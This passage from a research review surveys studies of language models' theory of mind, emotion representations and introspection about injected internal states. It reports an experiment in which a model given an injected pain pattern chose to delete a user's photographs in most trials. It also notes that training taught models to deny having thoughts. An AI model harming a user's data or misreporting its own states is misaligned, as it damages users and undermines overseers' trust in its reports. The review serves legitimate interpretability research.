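The evidence is still indirect. The *AttuneBench* participants reported their feelings and preferences, but the models that predicted those feelings had not written the replies the participants judged. In Herbener and colleagues' study, raters scored empathy without access to what the students had been feeling. A direct test would have clients report, after each reply, what they were feeling and whether they felt understood, while the chatbot privately recorded its prediction of the feeling. It would also need to vary whether clients believed they were talking to a person, because the same sentence may comfort someone less when they know a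 machine wrote it.

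## How models arrive at their answers

A model that correctly predicts where Sally will look might be recalling how such stories usually end, tracking her belief with a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds, or using a general mechanism for handling outdated information. All three would produce the answer "basket", and even a correct answer on an altered story doesn't show whether the mechanism is specific to minds. If a model's weights are public, however, researchers can record every number it computes, change some of them, and run the same story again.

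### Copying part of a computation

Sahin and colleagues used causal mediation to study attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier words while a model processes the current one. Qwen has 40 of them in each of its 48 layers. The researchers ran the model on one story, saved a single head's output at the end of the prompt, and pasted it into the model's run on another story. If the answer changes, that head carries information that affects the answer.

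The meaning of the shift depends on which pair of stories is used. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane without her knowing. In the matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches the owner move it to Elm Avenue. She would look for it on Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is out of date only in the first.

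Suppose the researchers paste a head's output from the story where she missed the move into the story where she watched it. A head that carries only the word "Elm" will change nothing. A head that carries the information that the belief is out of date should push the model towards the truck's old location, Juniper Lane, which is not the right answer to either story. The score for each head is

score = (J − E after pasting) − (J − E before pasting)

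where J and E are the model's raw scores for "Juniper" and "Elm" as the next word. With invented numbers, if J is 2 and E is 8 before pasting, and J is 5 and E is 6 afterwards, the head's score is (5 − 6) − (2 − 8) = 5. The model still answers "Elm", but that one head has moved it most of the way to the other answer.

The researchers also paired stories in which Alice's belief is out of date in both but the streets are swapped, so only the answer changes. In other pairs, the answer changes and so does whether her belief is out of date.

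### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In Qwen, the divergence heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, affected the answer when a belief started or stopped matching the world. The retrieval heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46, affected it when the answer itself changed, and seem to fetch the right word from the story. When both things changed at once, the scores of all 1,920 heads were very close to the sum of their scores in the two simpler cases (r = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match). In Gemma, the divergence heads also came in earlier layers than the retrieval heads, and the scores added up in the same way.

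To test whether the divergence heads are specific to beliefs, Sahin and colleagues used two other tasks with the same structure. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. The other uses a few lines of Python code, and the question is what the variable b contains. If the program sets b = a.copy(), b keeps its old contents when a changes, just as Alice keeps her old belief after she has driven away. If it sets b = a, the two names refer to the same list, so b changes along with a. The Python task involves no story or person.

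Largely the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The correlation between the heads' scores was 0.87 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. But two tasks could use the same heads and still send different signals through them. The researchers therefore worked out how the outputs of 22 divergence heads differ, on average, between up-to-date and outdated cases in each task. They then added that difference to the heads' outputs while the model did another task. This is how far it pushed the model towards the wrong answer, as a percentage of the push from the task's own signal:

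| Task the model was doing | Signal taken from beliefs | Signal taken from photographs | Signal taken from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The signal from photographs worked as well on belief questions as the signal from beliefs did. Transfer to and from code was weaker, except from code to beliefs, so the tasks share much of the signal but not all of it.

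The divergence signal seems to act partly by directing the retrieval heads to the old or the current location. When Sahin and colleagues removed the signal just before the layers containing those heads, as the model processed false-belief stories, the heads drew more on the truck's current location than its old one. But the model's answer switched to the current location in only 5% of these stories. Adding the signal to true-belief stories switched the answer in 31% of them. Either other parts of the model also contribute to the answer, or the intervention was too crude to reverse it.

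These results are evidence against the idea that the model only recalls Sally-Anne stories, since remembering such stories would not help with Python. They are weaker evidence against machinery specific to beliefs, which Sahin and colleagues say they have not ruled out. Such machinery might act earlier in the prompt, because the researchers pasted outputs only at the last token, when the model is about to answer. By then the model may already have worked out that Alice missed the move, which takes some grasp of what people can see. For a photograph, it only has to work out whether the picture was taken before the move. The researchers cite work by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, who found that a signal inside a model depends on whether one character can observe another.

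The stories also came from only three templates, and each covered one person's belief after one change. Nobody has yet checked what the divergence heads do when a model fails on a story about glass containers. If they signal an outdated belief whenever a character leaves the room, they are responding to a cue that usually accompanies false beliefs.

### The comparison with people

In people, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. This doesn't establish that people have special machinery for minds and models don't, because the two kinds of study looked for different things. The brain-imaging comparison identifies regions that respond more to beliefs, so it leaves out any region that responds equally to both kinds of story. Sahin and colleagues started with the attention heads that matter for beliefs and tested whether they also matter elsewhere.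 People may therefore have shared machinery that the imaging comparison doesn't show, and the models may have belief-specific parts that the head-by-head search missed.

The brain region and the heads also seem to do different jobs. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Branden Bio and colleagues in which activity patterns in the right temporoparietal junction reflected what a person believed, whether or not the belief was true. The output of the divergence heads instead reflects whether something is out of date and carries little information about what it contains.

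The contrast shows that a system can pass simple false-belief stories largely with parts it also uses for photographs and computer code. Passing them is therefore poor evidence that a model has anything specialized for understanding minds. The model's method isn't necessarily worse, though. A general method for tracking outdated information gives the right answer about Alice, although it would not on its own explain what she wants or why she feels cheated.

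### Units shared with pragmatic understanding

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a method closer to that of the brain researchers. They asked whether models use the same parts for theory of mind as for pragmatics. Pragmatics means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with hints and irony. Across 48 open models, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its results on two general language tests did.

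Correlated scores could mean that some models are better at everything, so the researchers also looked inside 20 of the models. They had GPT-5 write new stories modelled on those from brain-imaging studies, such as false-belief stories and matching control stories about an out-of-date bus timetable. They found the units (individual numbers in a layer's output) whose activity differed most between the mental-state stories and the controls, and set these units, up to 1% of the total, to zero. For comparison, they set to zero an equal number of units whose activity hardly differed between the two kinds of story.

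Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, which supports the idea that the two abilities share parts. But much of the damage came simply from switching units off, since switching off the comparison units did about three quarters as much harm. On the study's statistical scale, theory-of-mind scores fell by 0.25, 0.06 more than with the comparison units off, and pragmatics scores fell by 0.30, 0.07 more.

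The extra harm also depended on which stories the researchers used to find the units. It appeared with the sets about beliefs and economic games but not with the set about irony and lies, which should be closest to pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. Switching off the units also hurt the models' tracking of objects in a text about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatics. The two abilities may therefore share a general skill of keeping track of who or what is where, which would fit Sahin and colleagues' results.

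### Beliefs and emotion-related activity

Some psychologists think that understanding beliefs draws on understanding feelings. Chulo and Joshi (2026) argue in *Decomposing Theory of Mind* that this holds for models. They tested a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, on 1,000 false-belief stories with two possible answers. They then steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, one that separates right from wrong answers to such stories, and accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. They had also trained simple detectors, called probes, for 45 mental activities, using short first-person stories that the model had written. During steering, the probes for perceiving and valuing emotions became more active, and those for analytical activities such as questioning became less active. Chulo and Joshi conclude that successful theory of mind in models depends on emotional understanding,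 not analysis.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Even after steering, the model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. It had initially favoured the wrong answer, so anything that made its choices more random would have raised its score. The test also lacked true-belief controls. The changes in the probes accompanied the improvement, but Chulo and Joshi did not test whether those changes caused it, for instance by blocking the emotion-related activity and checking whether the gain disappeared.

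There is stronger evidence that models represent emotions and that these representations affect what they do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of activity for each emotion. The patterns also responded to situations that didn't name a feeling. For example, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the patterns changed with the dose, although the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

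The same patterns influenced Claude's choices as an assistant. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity made it prefer that activity more, and adding the "hostile" pattern had the opposite effect. Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply any felt experience. They also found that the patterns follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text and do not by themselves keep a running record of any one individual's feelings, whether a character's or the assistant's. The model can use earlier parts of the text to recover who felt what.

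Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that models learn about emotions by predicting what people in their training text will do next, and that later training adapts this knowledge to the assistant. If so, a model uses the same representations for itself and others, as simulation theory would predict, but learned them from others first.

### Reports about an injected thought

In Goldman's version of simulation theory, the observer also has to notice her own feeling, so it matters whether models can detect their own internal states. Asking them isn't enough, because they could imitate the many descriptions of inner life in their training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead put a known state into a model and checked whether its report changed. He recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produces in a model made by Anthropic, his employer.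 He then added this pattern back while the model answered whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

When Lindsey used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it could not infer the thought from its own output. The production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected word.

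In another experiment, which did not ask the models to introspect, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had said it, and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" pattern at an earlier point, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. The model apparently used its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had intended the word.

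Open models also detect injections, but they usually can't identify what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 words. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its intelligible replies, but it named the right word in at most 14% at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

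At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this bias was low, it agreed 29% of the time that it now felt as though it had hands. It still answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had received an injection than when asked any of these control questions, so some detection remains after subtracting the bias. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in smaller models, injection mainly makes "yes" more likely whatever the question, and that stronger injections increase this bias without improving detection.

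*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection in Gemma 3 27B to a circuit. By default, a set of "gate" features makes the model answer "no". An injected pattern activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates. Before its later training on human preferences, the model lacked this circuit and claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Removing the internal direction that makes the trained model refuse requests raised correct detections from 11% to 64% and false alarms from zero to 7%. The ordinary rates may understate what the models can detect, because training has also taught them to deny having thoughts.

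### What such a report is about

People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, whereas others have to judge from outward signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, which a system has if it can find out something about itself that an observer with the same outside evidence cannot. Some apparent self-knowledge in models does not meet this definition. For example, a model can say how randomly it has been set to choose its words, but a different model can work this out equally well from the same text.

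Other results favour privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey also cites a study in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did, and it calls the evidence mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would behave, but that success on one task doesn't readily carry over to another.

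Nothing in the text of an injection experiment reveals the injection, so a model that detects it must be using information from its own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the models might only be noticing something odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the version with two answer options, often labelled these trials as injected thoughts. When the researchers added a third option, that the text was responsible, Llama did about as well as guessing and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. An alarm that goes off whenever a number exceeds a limit would also detect many injections without representing what the number means.

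Singh and colleagues test for a strong kind of introspection, meaning a dedicated capacity to inspect one's own states. If Carruthers is right that people know their own minds by interpreting them, people may not have that capacity either. The models' failure therefore matters most to accounts like Goldman's, which hold that people do have it.

The most relevant test for feelings used pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a pattern of activity in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected this pattern into three models and asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, and two smaller models hardly ever named it more often than their own altered text would explain. However, the information was present in the models' activity, where a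 simple classifier could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly. With extra training, the two smaller models reported the state correctly in every new task.

The injected pain also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under pain, compared with 16 to 29% under sadness. A model can thus be in a state that affects its choices without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is not good evidence that the state is absent.

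### Self-knowledge and understanding others

None of these experiments shows a model using a report of its own state to work out what somebody else believes or feels. One of Ferrara's controls comes near to testing this. He kept the pain pattern active while the model judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. At high strengths, the model reported pain in the passage about as often as in itself. The injected pattern was pushing whatever the model said towards pain, which made its judgement of the passage worse. The result therefore only superficially resembles the egocentric error of a person in a bad mood who thinks everyone else is miserable.

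*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) compared knowledge of oneself and of others more directly, in 28 models and a small group of people. In a text-based game, the player and a teammate see objects go into containers, and characters enter and leave the room. At the end, one character has to name what is in a container. The player can tell someone something, ask someone something, or do neither. The player loses half a point for telling or asking, and a right answer earns one point. If the player left the room while others stayed, its information may be out of date, so it should ask its teammate.

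When models had to act without reasoning first, the best recent ones matched people at judging what the teammate knew, but no model did notably better than guessing at recognising its own ignorance. Ackerman then asked six models the questions in words. They correctly answered 95% of questions about the teammate's knowledge and 99.7% about the teammate's false beliefs, but only 61.5% about their own knowledge, where guessing would get 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98% right about the teammate and 53% about itself. The models may have treated everything in the text as known to them, and so missed that "you" in the story had left the room. When models could reason in writing, several recent ones also matched people at judging their own knowledge.

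These models evidently did not need an accurate view of their own knowledge to judge a teammate's. Among the models that answered without reasoning, success at the self-knowledge task was also unrelated to success at any other task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they understand others by first consulting themselves, at least for beliefs.

But Ackerman's test measures whether a model can keep track of its role in a story, not whether it can detect an internal state, as Lindsey's experiments do. The test also covers only knowledge and ignorance. Ackerman leaves open whether the difference between self and others extends to feelings, where simulation theory relies most on introspection.
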